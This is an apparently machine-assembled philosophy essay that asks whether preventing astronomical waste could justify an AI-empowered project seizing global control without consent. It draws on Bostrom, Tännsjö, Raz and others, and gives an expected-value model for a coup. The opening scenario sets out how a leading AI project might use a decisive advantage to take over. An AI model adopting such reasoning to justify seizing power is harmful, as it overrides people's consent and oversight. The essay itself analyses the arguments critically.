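# Could preventing astronomical waste justify a world authority imposed without consent?

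## What is being asked, and the ideas it depends on

Astronomical waste is a term from moral philosophy for the value that people lose when they leave the resources of the universe unused, use them late, or destroy them. A race to settle space could destroy a lot of these resources, because if several groups set out for the stars at once, each has a reason to use up whatever it finds to reach the next star before the others. A world authority, a body that can make and enforce rules for everyone, at least on expansion into space, might prevent this waste. The world could agree to set one up, but it is harder to say whether the value at stake could justify someone in taking that authority without the consent of the people who would live under it.

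Suppose one government's AI project has pulled far ahead of all others. Its machines can design and build spacecraft and weapons faster than any rival can copy them. Two other states are about a year from launching probes that could settle nearby stars and build more probes there. A probe travelling at a good fraction of the speed of light is hard to catch, so anyone who wants to prevent a race has to act before launch. The project's leaders find that they could disable every rival launch site, probably without killing anyone, and keep the sites disabled. They think a treaty would take ten years, and they sincerely believe they would share out the stars fairly.

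The case is invented, but people who study AI take something like it seriously. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the effects of advanced AI, describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across all kinds of tasks) could become a de facto world government. If that AI quickly led to systems far beyond human ability, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. It might then disarm every other military without bloodshed, or take control of space resources and exclude everyone else. Forethought calls this speculative. It also thinks a private company is less likely than a state to get that far, because the company's own government could see what was happening and take over the company.

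### How much there is to lose

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave the best-known estimate of what humanity loses by not colonising space. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, and took it to hold about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star and built with advanced nanotechnology might perform 10⁴² operations per second, so computers powered by all the stars might perform 10⁵⁵. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer, so the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century without colonisation means the loss of 10³⁸ possible lives. A century has some three billion seconds, so roughly 10²⁹ possible lives are lost for every second of delay.

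Bostrom gives a second figure for the many people who will object to counting simulated minds. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would prevent over 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives. This is lower than the first figure by a factor of 10¹⁶, but Bostrom thinks the exact numbers don't matter, because even the lower one is huge. The supercluster is also a small part of what lies within reach. According to the cosmology paper *A Map of the Universe*, radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars.

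Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying to colonise space. An existential risk is the risk of an outcome that destroys intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could bring colonisation forward by only years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

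This reasoning fits the total view, according to which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist. Bostrom argues that people who are not strict utilitarians can also accept the reasoning if a significant part of what they value keeps increasing with the number of good lives and they do not discount the future too heavily.

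On the person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, and this gives very different results. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out some of these results for the decision to build AI far more capable than people. His simplest model compares 40 remaining years of life without such AI to about 1,400 years if it cures ageing. Building it then raises the life expectancy of people alive today as long as the chance that it kills everyone at once is below about 97 per cent. Somebody who holds the total view, by contrast, would wait ten million years to remove one percentage point of that risk. A reader who cares only about existing people will see little at stake in a race for distant galaxies, unless those people live long enough to go there and can use what they find.

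### Delay, failure and destruction

Bostrom's phrase no longer refers only to the loss from delay. According to *Astronomical waste*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, writers now often use it to mean the loss from an expansion that fails or goes badly. A colonisation race adds another loss, the resources destroyed along the way. These losses differ enormously in size, so anyone weighing a seizure of control has to distinguish between them.

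Delaying expansion loses an immense amount of value in absolute terms but a tiny share of the total. The universe is about ten billion years old and does not seem to be running down faster than that age would suggest, so the wiki entry estimates that a decade's delay loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value. Failure to expand can lose nearly all of it, so even a 0.1 per cent chance of failure means an expected loss of about a thousandth of the total, a million times the loss from a decade's delay. The loss from a race depends on the fraction of resources it destroys. At a billionth per decade, a race that destroyed one per cent of what humanity could reach would be about as bad as a hundred million years of delay.

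Ten years of treaty talks would lose about a billionth of the value, provided nobody launched in the meantime, so the project's leaders cannot justify haste by the delay alone. Their only ground for it is that rivals will launch first. Bostrom's exchange rate also weakens their case, because if taking control raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would lose as much in expectation as a race that wasted one per cent of the value. The figure of 10²⁹ lives per second describes the size of the whole, so it does not help the leaders judge what share they would save or risk.

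### The race, and who could stop it

In a colonisation race, uncoordinated groups compete to claim stars and galaxies first. If the first group to reach a star keeps it, a group that turns half of each star system into faster and tougher probes will tend to beat one that uses a tenth that way and lives on the rest. The slower group must match the faster one or settle for what remains. Both might prefer a gentler pace, but neither can slow down alone without losing stars to the other, and the resources they put into probes can't be used for anything else. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a frontier on which the fastest sustainable expansion wins. A later paper, *Space races*, treats it as an open question whether even very aggressive settlers would use up most of the resources.

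In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) lists this race among the problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. His remedy is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone followed and that enforced itself. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify while independent colonies existed in space. Bostrom thinks singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and he warns that trying to create one by force when opponents have real power could be damaging and dangerous.

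The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes a world government as all humankind united under one common political authority. An authority over space launches sounds more modest. It might have one rule, that nobody sends a probe out of the solar system without permission, and leave everything else to existing states. Albert Einstein's 1946 proposal also focused on a single danger. He wanted a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, under a constitution that governments and nations would approve.

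Even a launch authority with narrow rules would need broad power, however. To keep up a ban, it has to be able to stop anyone who might break it, including states with armies, and it has to stay ahead as their technology improves. That is most of what Bostrom means by preventing threats to one's own supremacy. A time limit would restrict the authority in another way. Forethought favours putting the first AGI project under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a certain number of years, as happened with the satellite organisation Intelsat. The leaders in the case could take control on similar terms and hold the rivals back only until a treaty exists, though everyone else would have to trust them to give up control.

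### Being right to act and having the right to rule

The political philosopher A. John Simmons (1999) argues in *Justification and Legitimacy* that a state can be justified without having the right to make rules that others must follow. If the same is true here, the leaders could have been right to disable the launch sites and still have no right to make rules for space that everyone else must follow.

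His everyday comparison is a firm that clears snow from a street. The firm does the work well, its customers are glad of it, and the street is better for having it. This justifies the firm, in the sense that there is sufficient moral reason for it to exist. It does not entitle the firm to clear the drive of a neighbour who never signed up and then bill her. She has no duty to pay, though she does have a reason not to damage the firm's ploughs.

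For Simmons, a state is in the same position. Its virtues may justify it, and they give people reasons not to undermine it. Legitimacy is a separate right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply, and to coerce them if they don't. Those people have a corresponding duty to obey. Both the right and the duty have to come from dealings between the state and each person, which means consent on the view he draws from John Locke. Simmons concludes that a minimal state, which only protects people, would have no greater right to enforce justice than a group of its own subjects if it were imposed entirely by force, even if it protected everybody.

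The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* contains a closer parallel to the launch sites. An army may be justified in occupying a country and coercing its inhabitants if this is necessary to stop a third country's aggression. But the inhabitants may have no duty to obey the army, and may even be justified in trying to escape its control.

Not all philosophers separate these ideas in the same way. Many who are influenced by Kant use the same arguments to justify a state and to establish its right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) summarises William Edmundson's view that a legitimate state may issue commands, but that people have a moral duty to obey them only if further conditions hold. In the case of the probes, then, a verdict on disabling the sites does not settle whether the project may govern launches from then on, or whether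 a rival who quietly rebuilds a launch site does anything wrong.

### The argument for seizure

The case for taking control can be put in five premises.

1. An uncoordinated race to settle space would waste much of the value that humanity could otherwise realise there.
2. Only a single authority over expansion can prevent the race.
3. The world cannot create that authority by consent in time.
4. This actor can create it, and would use it well.
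5. Stakes this large override the objections to taking power without consent.

If all five premises are true, the actor is justified in seizing control. The first two draw on Bostrom's two early papers, but he does not argue for the fifth in either one.

The first three are mainly claims of fact, and a person of any moral outlook can doubt them. Accepting them doesn't settle the question. Rousseau held something close to the third about an eighteenth-century plan for a federation of European princes. He thought the princes would never agree to it, so only a revolution could bring it about. He then doubted whether anyone should want it, since the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts.

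Four moral positions differ on the last two premises. Proceduralists deny the fifth premise because they think the right to rule depends at least partly on how a ruler gained power and makes decisions. Many of them also believe in side constraints, which are moral limits on what anyone may do to people, even to bring about a better outcome. Threshold deontologists think these limits can be overridden once the stakes pass some level, so they deny the fifth premise in ordinary politics and have to decide whether the loss of galaxies is large enough to change their answer. A proceduralist could also allow the leaders to disable the launch sites but deny that they have a right to govern afterwards.

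Another group accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but rejects the second half of premise 4. They think a well-meaning actor who feels sure they would use such power well should distrust that feeling and refuse the power.

Instrumentalists, who hold that the right to rule depends on the results of the rule, need not deny any premise, but they would rewrite the fifth. If the authority governs well, they see no objection left for the stakes to override. People who appeal to an emergency argue similarly, although the permission they grant may end when the emergency ends.

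The remaining people think outcomes alone can justify the seizure, whether or not the ruler counts as legitimate, so they accept premise 5 as it stands. They can still tell the project's leaders not to seize the launch sites, but only by arguing that one of the other four premises is false or too doubtful to rely on.

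## The case that the value at stake justifies seizing control

The nearest published defence of such a seizure concerns climate change. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a utilitarian philosopher at Stockholm University, thinks that global heating and nuclear weapons could end humanity, that only a world government could remove the danger, and that a coup is the best remaining hope of getting one in time. He made this argument in an article, *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism* (2019), and a book, *From Despotism to Democracy* (2023).

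### Tännsjö's case for a coup

Tännsjö starts from the total view, so he would impose heavy sacrifices on the present generation if humanity's survival required them. To support this, he imagines someone who must have one of two children. The first would have a life barely worth living and be the last individual in the universe. The second would be very happy and have happy descendants for many generations. Some philosophers hold that only people who exist at some time can have a moral complaint. On their view, the parent may choose the first child, because that child has no complaint and nobody else will exist to make one. Tännsjö finds this absurd and thinks the total view best explains why.

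The example doesn't fully support his argument, because the second child is also much happier than the first. Anyone who thinks it better to have the happier of two possible children will choose her without giving any weight to her descendants.

The total view also implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion extremely happy people, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. In *Who Cares?*, Tännsjö (2021) accepts this. He prefers a humanity that continues indefinitely with lives just worth living to ten billion happy people who are the last there will ever be, as long as the continuing humanity has more happiness in total.

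The next step in the argument is a collective action problem. A state's own emissions do it no noticeable harm, so each state does best if all the others cut theirs and it doesn't. A world government could solve this by making laws that bind everyone, but states that try to create one by agreement face a similar problem, because no state wants to give up its army until it sees the others giving up theirs. In an earlier book, Tännsjö proposed a gradual route in which the United Nations would have an elected assembly and states with safe borders would trade their national defence for security guarantees. He now calls that plan naive because it might take centuries.

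So Tännsjö reverses the order, with world government first and democracy later. Of the bodies that might carry out a coup, he settles on the UN Security Council, because the Bilderberg Group and the World Economic Forum have neither money nor soldiers, and the World Bank has only money. The idea came to him in 2018, when he saw the Council's members meeting at a country house in Sweden and it struck him that they were ordinary people. They would have to collude personally, with tacit support from their governments and without anyone using the veto. Once they had taken power, no state could leave, so none could free-ride, whereas a treaty between sovereign states can break down at any time. The new government would enforce its decisions with sanctions and the armies of its powerful members. It would deal only with global heating, because otherwise it would soon fall into disrepute. Tännsjö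 expects it to be unstable and thinks it would seek legitimacy by offering people democracy.

He grants in *Précis av Från despoti till demokrati* (2025), a summary of the book in eight theses, that the attempt to set up the despotism might itself wipe out humanity. In *Svar till mina kommentatorer* (2025), a reply to his critics, he also concedes that the despots would hardly step down willingly and that people would have to fight for democracy. He still thinks the despotism is worth these risks, arguing that nearly everyone who has ever lived has lived under some kind of despot and that their lives were normally worth living. When the philosopher Åsa Wikforss told him in a debate, perhaps as a joke, that she would rather be dead than live under a global despotism, he was astonished.

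Tännsjö's critics in *Filosofisk tidskrift* (2025), a Swedish philosophy journal, mostly doubt his factual claims. Emil Andersson points out that Tännsjö rejects negotiation because it is unlikely to succeed, but a plan to take over every nuclear arsenal on Earth also looks unlikely to succeed. Tännsjö answers that a small group of conspirators can coordinate more easily than states can, because individuals don't have to put national self-interest first. This answer is weak because the conspirators need their governments to hold back their vetoes and lend their armies, and by his own account governments put their own interests first. Eva Erman (2025) notes that his case depends on empirical premises that are hard to test, and suggests that a few strong states might form a federation instead. Tännsjö keeps that option open but doubts that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could manage it.

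### From survival to wasted stars

Much of this carries over to space, because a colonisation race is also a collective-action problem. Tännsjö mentions a historical parallel to an AI project with a short lead. In the 1940s, while only the West had nuclear weapons, it might have been able to conquer the world and set up a new political order. According to Tännsjö, Bertrand Russell argued that the West should take this chance, though scholars dispute whether Russell wanted to use the bomb or only to threaten the Soviet Union with it. The chance disappeared when the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

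But much of his argument's force comes from the threat of extinction, which would destroy everything, including the people he asks to make sacrifices. They therefore have reasons of their own to accept a despot. A race for distant galaxies might destroy a tenth or even nine tenths of what humanity could reach and leave everyone now alive unharmed.

This also affects how much support a coup could get. Tännsjö counts on a visible crisis, with seas perhaps two metres higher and crowds in the streets of the most powerful countries. He doesn't need a majority to join in, and cites a survey in which 8 per cent of Egyptians and 16 per cent of Tunisians reported taking part in the Arab Spring protests. It is hard to imagine even 8 per cent of any country protesting over astronomical waste, so the leaders of the AI project would probably have to act without a popular movement behind them.

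One of Tännsjö's replies to Andersson fails if humanity can settle space. Andersson worries that a utilitarian world government would neglect the worst-off people alive today in order to create more and happier people later. Tännsjö replies that it is hard to see what a government could do for future happiness beyond ensuring that there are sentient beings in the future. That may be true of a government confined to Earth. But if there are 10¹³ stars to settle, a government could always do more, and a consistent total utilitarian would have a standing reason to take resources from people alive today to do it.

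### Comparing the attempt with restraint

Suppose the project's leaders care only about how much value the future contains. They can then compare two sums. Let V be the value humanity would realise if nothing went wrong, and let

- p be the chance of a race if they don't seize control,
- w be the fraction of V that a race would destroy,
- s be the chance that their attempt succeeds,
- q be the fraction of V that the new authority would realise, and
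- d be the fraction of the remaining value that a failed attempt would destroy, for instance by starting a war.

If they hold back, the expected value is

V(1 − pw).

If they make the attempt, it is

V[sq + (1 − s)(1 − d)(1 − pw)].

The first term in the brackets covers success. The second covers failure, after which the world faces the same chance of a race with less left to lose. The attempt has the higher expected value only if

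q > (1 − pw)(1 + d(1 − s)/s).

The table gives the smallest q that would make the attempt worthwhile when d is 0.2. All the numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Chance of a race (p) | Fraction destroyed (w) | q needed if s = 0.9 | q needed if s = 0.5 | q needed if s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 1.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

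Where the table shows a number above 1, the attempt would not be worth making even if the authority governed perfectly, because no authority can realise more than all of the value. If the attempt has an even chance of success, and there is an even chance of a race that destroys 30 per cent of the value, the leaders should not attempt it however well they would govern. If a race is 90 per cent likely and would destroy 90 per cent of the value, they need to realise only a little more than 23 per cent, so even a fairly bad government would be good enough.

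Tännsjö's case fits the same formula with w set at 1, because extinction destroys everything. In an example from his book, he puts the chance of nuclear war at 10 per cent a year, or about 65 per cent over ten years. If such a war killed everyone, and s and d were 0.5 and 0.2, a despotism would have to realise only about 42 per cent of the possible value. If a failed coup would also kill everyone, the figure rises to 70 per cent. His readers may find that tolerable, but someone who wants to prevent a race can reach similar figures only if the race would be nearly as destructive as extinction.

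A world government can do more harm than good even if it is certain to prevent extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, describes governments deciding whether to form a strong world government because terrorists could soon kill everyone with engineered diseases. The new government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also reduce diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, permanently lowering the value of civilisation by 5 per cent. The essay separates what an action gains by making catastrophe less likely from its effect on how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Here the gain is 1 per cent of the value of the future and the loss is 5 per cent, so the governments should refuse, even though they would be acting by agreement and with no risk of failure.

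The formula treats q as an average, so an authority with equal chances of realising all of the value or none of it has the same q as one certain to realise half. A risk-averse person would want to know which kind of authority was being proposed.

### Where the size of the cosmos matters

V multiplies both sums, so it cancels. If astronomers found that humanity could reach twice as many stars, the attempt and restraint would both be worth twice as much, and the choice would stay the same. The leaders' choice depends only on p, w, s, q and d, which are all fractions.

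V does matter when weighed against harms that don't grow with the size of the cosmos, such as the deaths of people who resist and everyone's loss of the right to govern themselves. Suppose the attempt would raise the expected value of the future by one part in a trillion. If V were only 10²³ lives, Bostrom's lower figure for the supercluster, that improvement would be worth a hundred billion lives, more than ten times the number of people now alive. Anyone who judges only by adding up lives would then accept almost any harm to the present population.

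A large V also multiplies the effect of errors in the estimates. In the first case in the table, with an even chance of success and a perfect authority, restraint realises 85 per cent of V and the attempt 84 per cent. If a failed attempt would destroy 15 per cent of the remaining value instead of 20, the attempt realises about 86 per cent. An expected loss of one per cent of V then becomes a gain of about one per cent. Nobody could estimate the damage from a failed coup precisely enough to tell which figure is right.

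V may also be much smaller than Bostrom's figures suggest. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on the value of preventing extinction, begins with a model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the expected value of the whole future is only four times the value of one century. If it is 0.1 per cent, the expected value is nearly a thousand times that of one century. Most futures in the model end long before anyone could use distant galaxies. People who think the world is very dangerous should therefore place a lower expected value on the future, unless the danger soon passes.

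A defender of seizure could reply that a permanent authority might make the danger pass. In the same model, cutting the risk by 90 per cent in every future century is worth 45 times as much as the present century, even if the risk starts at 20 per cent. The paper expresses doubt that institutions founded today could last for millions of years. A singleton might, but then the case for it depends on making its rule nearly impossible to end.

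### Whether fewer stars means less value

So far w has stood for a fraction of value, but a race directly destroys resources. On the total view, the fraction of value lost is close to the fraction of resources lost, since more stars can support more happy lives, but on most other views the two can differ.

Bostrom considered what the stars would be worth to people already alive. Even if some of them live long enough to use distant resources, their loss depends on how much good the extra resources would do them. He notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, though he adds that future technology might turn resources into vastly longer lives and greater mental powers. If a race destroyed nine tenths of the Virgo Supercluster, the rest would still contain more than a hundred stars for each person now alive. To justify seizing control of the world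 to save the other nine tenths, somebody who cares only about these people would need to believe that a thousand stars are much better for a person than a hundred.

Some person-affecting views also cover future people. They match each person in a smaller population with someone in a larger one and compare how well the two lives go. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that these views tend to agree with the total view about bad AI futures, because a large population will exist either way and the futures differ only in how well it fares. That agreement doesn't help the project's leaders. The main benefit of a seizure is preventing a race that could leave fewer people, which is little or no loss on these views if those people live equally well. These views still count the full loss if the leaders' authority treats a huge population badly, which is the main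 risk of a seizure.

The same thing happens if value has an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a utopia of a hundred billion people, free, safe and wonderfully happy, and suggests that risking it at odds of 999 to 1 for any better future, however large, would go against common sense. We can model this by letting value rise with total well-being but level off, as the function tanh does. Suppose the full resources of the cosmos would put us at 30 on the horizontal axis and a race would leave us at 3. The race would destroy 90 per cent of the resources but reduce value by only half of one per cent.

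One can also doubt that V is positive. Pessimists from Schopenhauer to David Benatar have thought that life contains more bad than good. Tännsjö answers that evolution has probably made most of us moderately happy most of the time, since happy creatures want to go on living, but he admits that this is speculation. Lars Bergström points out in *Filosofisk tidskrift* that if despots who shared Tännsjö's utilitarianism came to believe that the future would be terrible, they might exterminate humanity to maximise happiness.

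### Tiny chances and small claims

Many people distrust arguments that set a tiny chance of an enormous benefit against a certain loss. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a choice between saving a thousand lives for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody. They regard this problem as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, but reply that the alternatives are worse. A theory that refuses such gambles must at some point let a very slight drop in the chance of success outweigh any increase in the prize.

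The project in the example has a far better than one-in-a-trillion chance of success, so this objection hardly applies to it. If s is one in a million and d is 0.2, q must be about 200,000 times the fraction of value that restraint would realise. Expected value reasoning therefore rules out a hopeless coup without this objection, provided that failure would seriously damage the future. The objection matters when the only loss from failure would be present lives, because a large enough V can then outweigh those lives however small the chance of success.

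The objection that there are limits on aggregation is harder to answer. On some moral views, small benefits to many people can never add up to outweigh a grave harm to one person. A soldier who dies defending a launch site has a very strong claim against the attackers, while a possible person in a distant galaxy might gain only a minute increase in the chance of a good life. If claims as small as that don't add up, even 10²³ of them can't outweigh the soldier's.

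Greaves and MacAskill reply that this objection would also rule out some clear duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could make only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects. Yet in at least some cases like this, they argue, there is clearly a duty to fight, and the most natural explanation is that so much was at stake overall. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. A seizure of control differs even more from those examples, because it harms identified people who have refused consent. Karri Heikkinen argues in a Global Priorities Institute working paper that defenders of the far future would do better to attack limits on aggregation directly than to try to accommodate them.

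### Whether high stakes override side constraints

Even if seizing control had the best expected outcome, it would not follow that anyone ought to do it. Greaves and MacAskill try to derive what people ought to do from the value of expected outcomes, without assuming that only outcomes matter. Their stakes-sensitivity argument has two premises. The first is that one ought to choose a near-best option when an enormous amount of value is at stake, no serious side constraints apply, and the option requires comparatively little personal sacrifice. The second is that the most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions.

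Both premises include the condition about side constraints, so the argument doesn't extend to a violent seizure of power. It was designed for people choosing a charity or a career. Greaves and MacAskill allow that some acts, such as torture, may be wrong whatever the stakes. They also deny that their view would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term effects. Constraints that serious may be absolute or nearly so, and there is almost always another way to get a similar long-term benefit. They say liberal democracy could have come to France without the Terror.

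The project's leaders might claim that their plan violates no serious constraint, because they would disable machines and probably kill nobody. That is plausible for a single act of sabotage. But to keep the sites disabled, they would have to threaten every state with force for as long as anyone might launch, and most people who believe in side constraints would consider that a serious violation.

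An earlier version of the argument would have given the leaders more support. As Mogensen reports in *Staking Our Future*, Greaves and MacAskill first relied on a principle that constraints tend to be insignificant when the stakes are high, so we should simply do whatever is best. Mogensen argues that there are strong grounds to reject this principle. He also raises the non-identity problem, which is that what we do now changes who will be born, so a worse future may contain nobody we have made worse off. If duties are owed to particular people, we may have no duty to bring about a better future. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would undercut most of the duty to fight climate change, since most of the people climate change will harm are not yet born, and climate policy will also change who they are.

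Someone could still defend seizure with a stronger principle. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the EA Forum, calls the 2021 principle extremely modest and points out that moderate deontologists already let high enough stakes override even the most serious constraints. This view, threshold deontology, is the best way to argue from the value of the cosmos to premise 5. But if the threshold is a number of lives, even a trillion, V is so large that a tiny improvement in the odds will exceed it, and the constraint will protect nobody from a person who claims to have found such an improvement. To avoid this, a threshold deontologist could also require strong evidence that the act will work, or take into account how much each person stands to lose. The leaders would then have to show more than a very large V.

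## The case that good results or an emergency can make rule legitimate without consent

Instrumentalists think people have no right to consent to who rules them. If that is correct, the project's leaders would not need stakes high enough to override such a right. People who appeal to an emergency concede more to the critics of seizure, because they accept that rights and fair procedures normally settle who may rule. But they think a grave enough danger can suspend both for a time.

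### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave instrumentalism its best-known form. His normal justification thesis is that a party normally has authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by accepting its directives as binding than by relying on her own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with taxes. People already have reason to give a fair share to the common good, and an authority helps them do it by setting up a fair and efficient system, so a taxpayer should pay her bill instead of working out her own share. Consent has only a small role in Raz's account. According to *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017), it makes the difference only when a regime would otherwise fall just short of legitimacy.

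A launch authority could pass Raz's test for the racers. Suppose two states are about to launch for the same hundred stars. If they race, each claims fifty, burns half of those to keep level, and keeps 25. If both go slowly, each burns only five and keeps 45. Neither can trust the other to go slowly, so both would do better under an authority that made them do so. Raz thinks the ability to secure this kind of coordination is a major source of political authorities' legitimacy, and perhaps the main one.

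The leaders' authority would be narrow, though. A state sure of claiming all hundred stars would keep fifty by racing, so it would have no self-interested reason to obey. Raz also justifies authority separately for each person and subject. The leaders might have the authority to hold two evenly matched rivals to a launch limit but none over how anyone divides the stars.

To bind the stronger state as well, the leaders would have to appeal to the value that the race would destroy, and most of that value belongs to people who may never exist. According to Kirby, Raz thinks that reasons are facts that generally hold whatever anyone believes, and that they all derive from what is good. So if the total view is true, every state has a powerful reason to prevent the waste, even if its citizens find that view absurd, and it could have a duty to obey an authority that helped it act on that reason.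 If a person-affecting view is true, the state may have almost no such reason. The leaders' right to rule would therefore depend on which theory of population ethics was correct.

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz added a requirement that makes this a weak foundation. People must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, through an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about the value of creating people, so it is hard to see how a citizen's or a foreign ministry's inquiry could settle the question. Kirby doubts that Raz can keep the requirement, which the project's leaders would want him to drop. Raz needs it to show that people who obey an authority still act on their own judgement, but he has to drop it to defend a government that promotes the true good among citizens who reject that good.

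Placani raises a different worry in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, that meeting Raz's test only gives people reason to act as if they faced an authority. This matters a great deal after a seizure. Once the project controls every launch site, obeying it may be a rival's best option, but so might obeying a competent invader.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano makes a similar point with the example of George, who opposes the Nazis but agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he knows he will be bad at it. George slows weapons production more by following Nazi orders incompetently than he could by refusing the job. On Raz's test, the Nazis therefore seem to have authority over him, which is hard to believe. Nathan Adams would repair the test by requiring that an authority also be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with its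 power. The leaders may think they meet this requirement, but their rivals would need some evidence of it.

Raz makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as choosing one's friends. The exception doesn't cover burning a galaxy, because that harms other people. Deciding what kind of society to found there is more like choosing one's friends, so even a wise launch authority might have no right to tell settlers how to live.

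### Better results, and rescue

Richard Arneson defends a simpler instrumentalism in *Debate: Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003). He agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic. But he thinks democracy is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. If some other arrangement did better, democracy would lose its claim to legitimacy.

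This standard would be hard for the leaders to meet, because they would have to do better than every feasible alternative. Those alternatives include an uncoordinated race, but perhaps also a temporary pause or a ban that several states enforce together. The standard also concerns results over time, so when the leaders seized power, they could only predict that their rule would turn out to be legitimate. Arneson writes of consequences for people, and the prediction seems much more plausible if "people" includes those who will exist only if the authority succeeds.

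Christopher Wellman, a political philosopher, bases his argument on the danger to others. He thinks a state may coerce people who never agreed to it because this is necessary to rescue everyone from the violence and disorder of life without a state. Similarly, in a smaller emergency, someone may take a stranger's car without permission in order to drive an injured person to hospital, if there is no other way and the burden on the owner is modest.

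Wellman treats the duty to obey separately, because one citizen's obedience usually has no noticeable effect on whether the state can protect people. He derives the duty from fairness, arguing that anyone who benefits from a reasonably just shared effort should do her part in it. A duty to obey a launch ban is easier to defend than a duty to obey most laws, because each state's obedience would make an obvious difference. A single state that broke the ban could start the race.

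But a rescue requires someone in danger. If the race goes ahead and fewer people ever live, the people who would otherwise have lived are not in danger, because they never exist. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, raise the same difficulty about extinction: "To whom have we acted unjustly if none come to exist?" The leaders therefore cannot use Wellman's argument to appeal to the largest part of the value at stake.

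An authority could claim to rescue people whom a race to settle space would endanger. Rival colonies might fight, or the race might produce settlers with wretched lives. Many political philosophers think we owe it to future people not to create them if their lives would fall below some decent minimum or if others would violate their rights. The authority could also claim to protect people on Earth from a war over launch sites. But these claims would justify it in stopping only the violence and misery, not a peaceful race that merely wasted stars.

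Philosophers who argue as Wellman does say that some ends are morally mandatory, meaning urgent enough to justify coercion without consent. The libertarian Robert Nozick argued that benefiting from a shared effort isn't enough to create a duty to join in. In his example, neighbours take turns entertaining the neighbourhood over a loudspeaker, and a resident who has enjoyed the broadcasts still has no duty to take a turn. The usual reply is that security, unlike the loudspeaker, is indispensable for a satisfactory life. By that standard, settling distant galaxies is more like the loudspeaker than like security, since many people already live satisfactory lives without it.

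Simmons objects to the argument even where the danger is real. He expects us to think that a state that annexed part of another against its will would have no right to rule there, even if it governed justly. An instrumentalist can answer that we react this way because actual annexations bring injustice and violence. The project's leaders can hardly use that answer, because people would have the same grounds for expecting injustice and violence from them.

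### Thresholds and supreme emergencies

Someone who rejects instrumentalism can still allow a seizure of power in extreme circumstances. Even Nozick, who treated rights as side constraints, left room for an exception to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Threshold deontologists build such exceptions into their theory. They may think it wrong to torture one person to save two others, or even a hundred, but permissible if it would save enough people.

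The legal philosopher Larry Alexander and others object that any such number is arbitrary. If the threshold is a thousand lives, we must let 999 people die rather than torture one person. If one more person is in danger, the torture becomes permissible, although nobody in this debate thinks that saving one life could justify it. A threshold deontologist can reply that a vague line can still separate clear cases. She can also deny that there is a separate number to choose, because the threshold is the point at which the lives at stake outweigh the right. This makes the number less arbitrary, but it also turns the right into a heavily weighted item in a cost-benefit calculation.

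For the launch sites, the kind of loss that can count towards the threshold matters more than the threshold itself, since Bostrom's figures would exceed almost any threshold. Schmidt and Barrett discuss a version of the stakes-sensitivity argument that omits Greaves and MacAskill's condition about side constraints. In this version, any kind of loss could count. Schmidt and Barrett say that many people find it hard to accept, but they also report John Halstead's argument that nearly every major theory of democracy leads to something similar. On his reading, these theories imply that when the moral stakes are very high, we should use whatever political procedure gives the better outcome.

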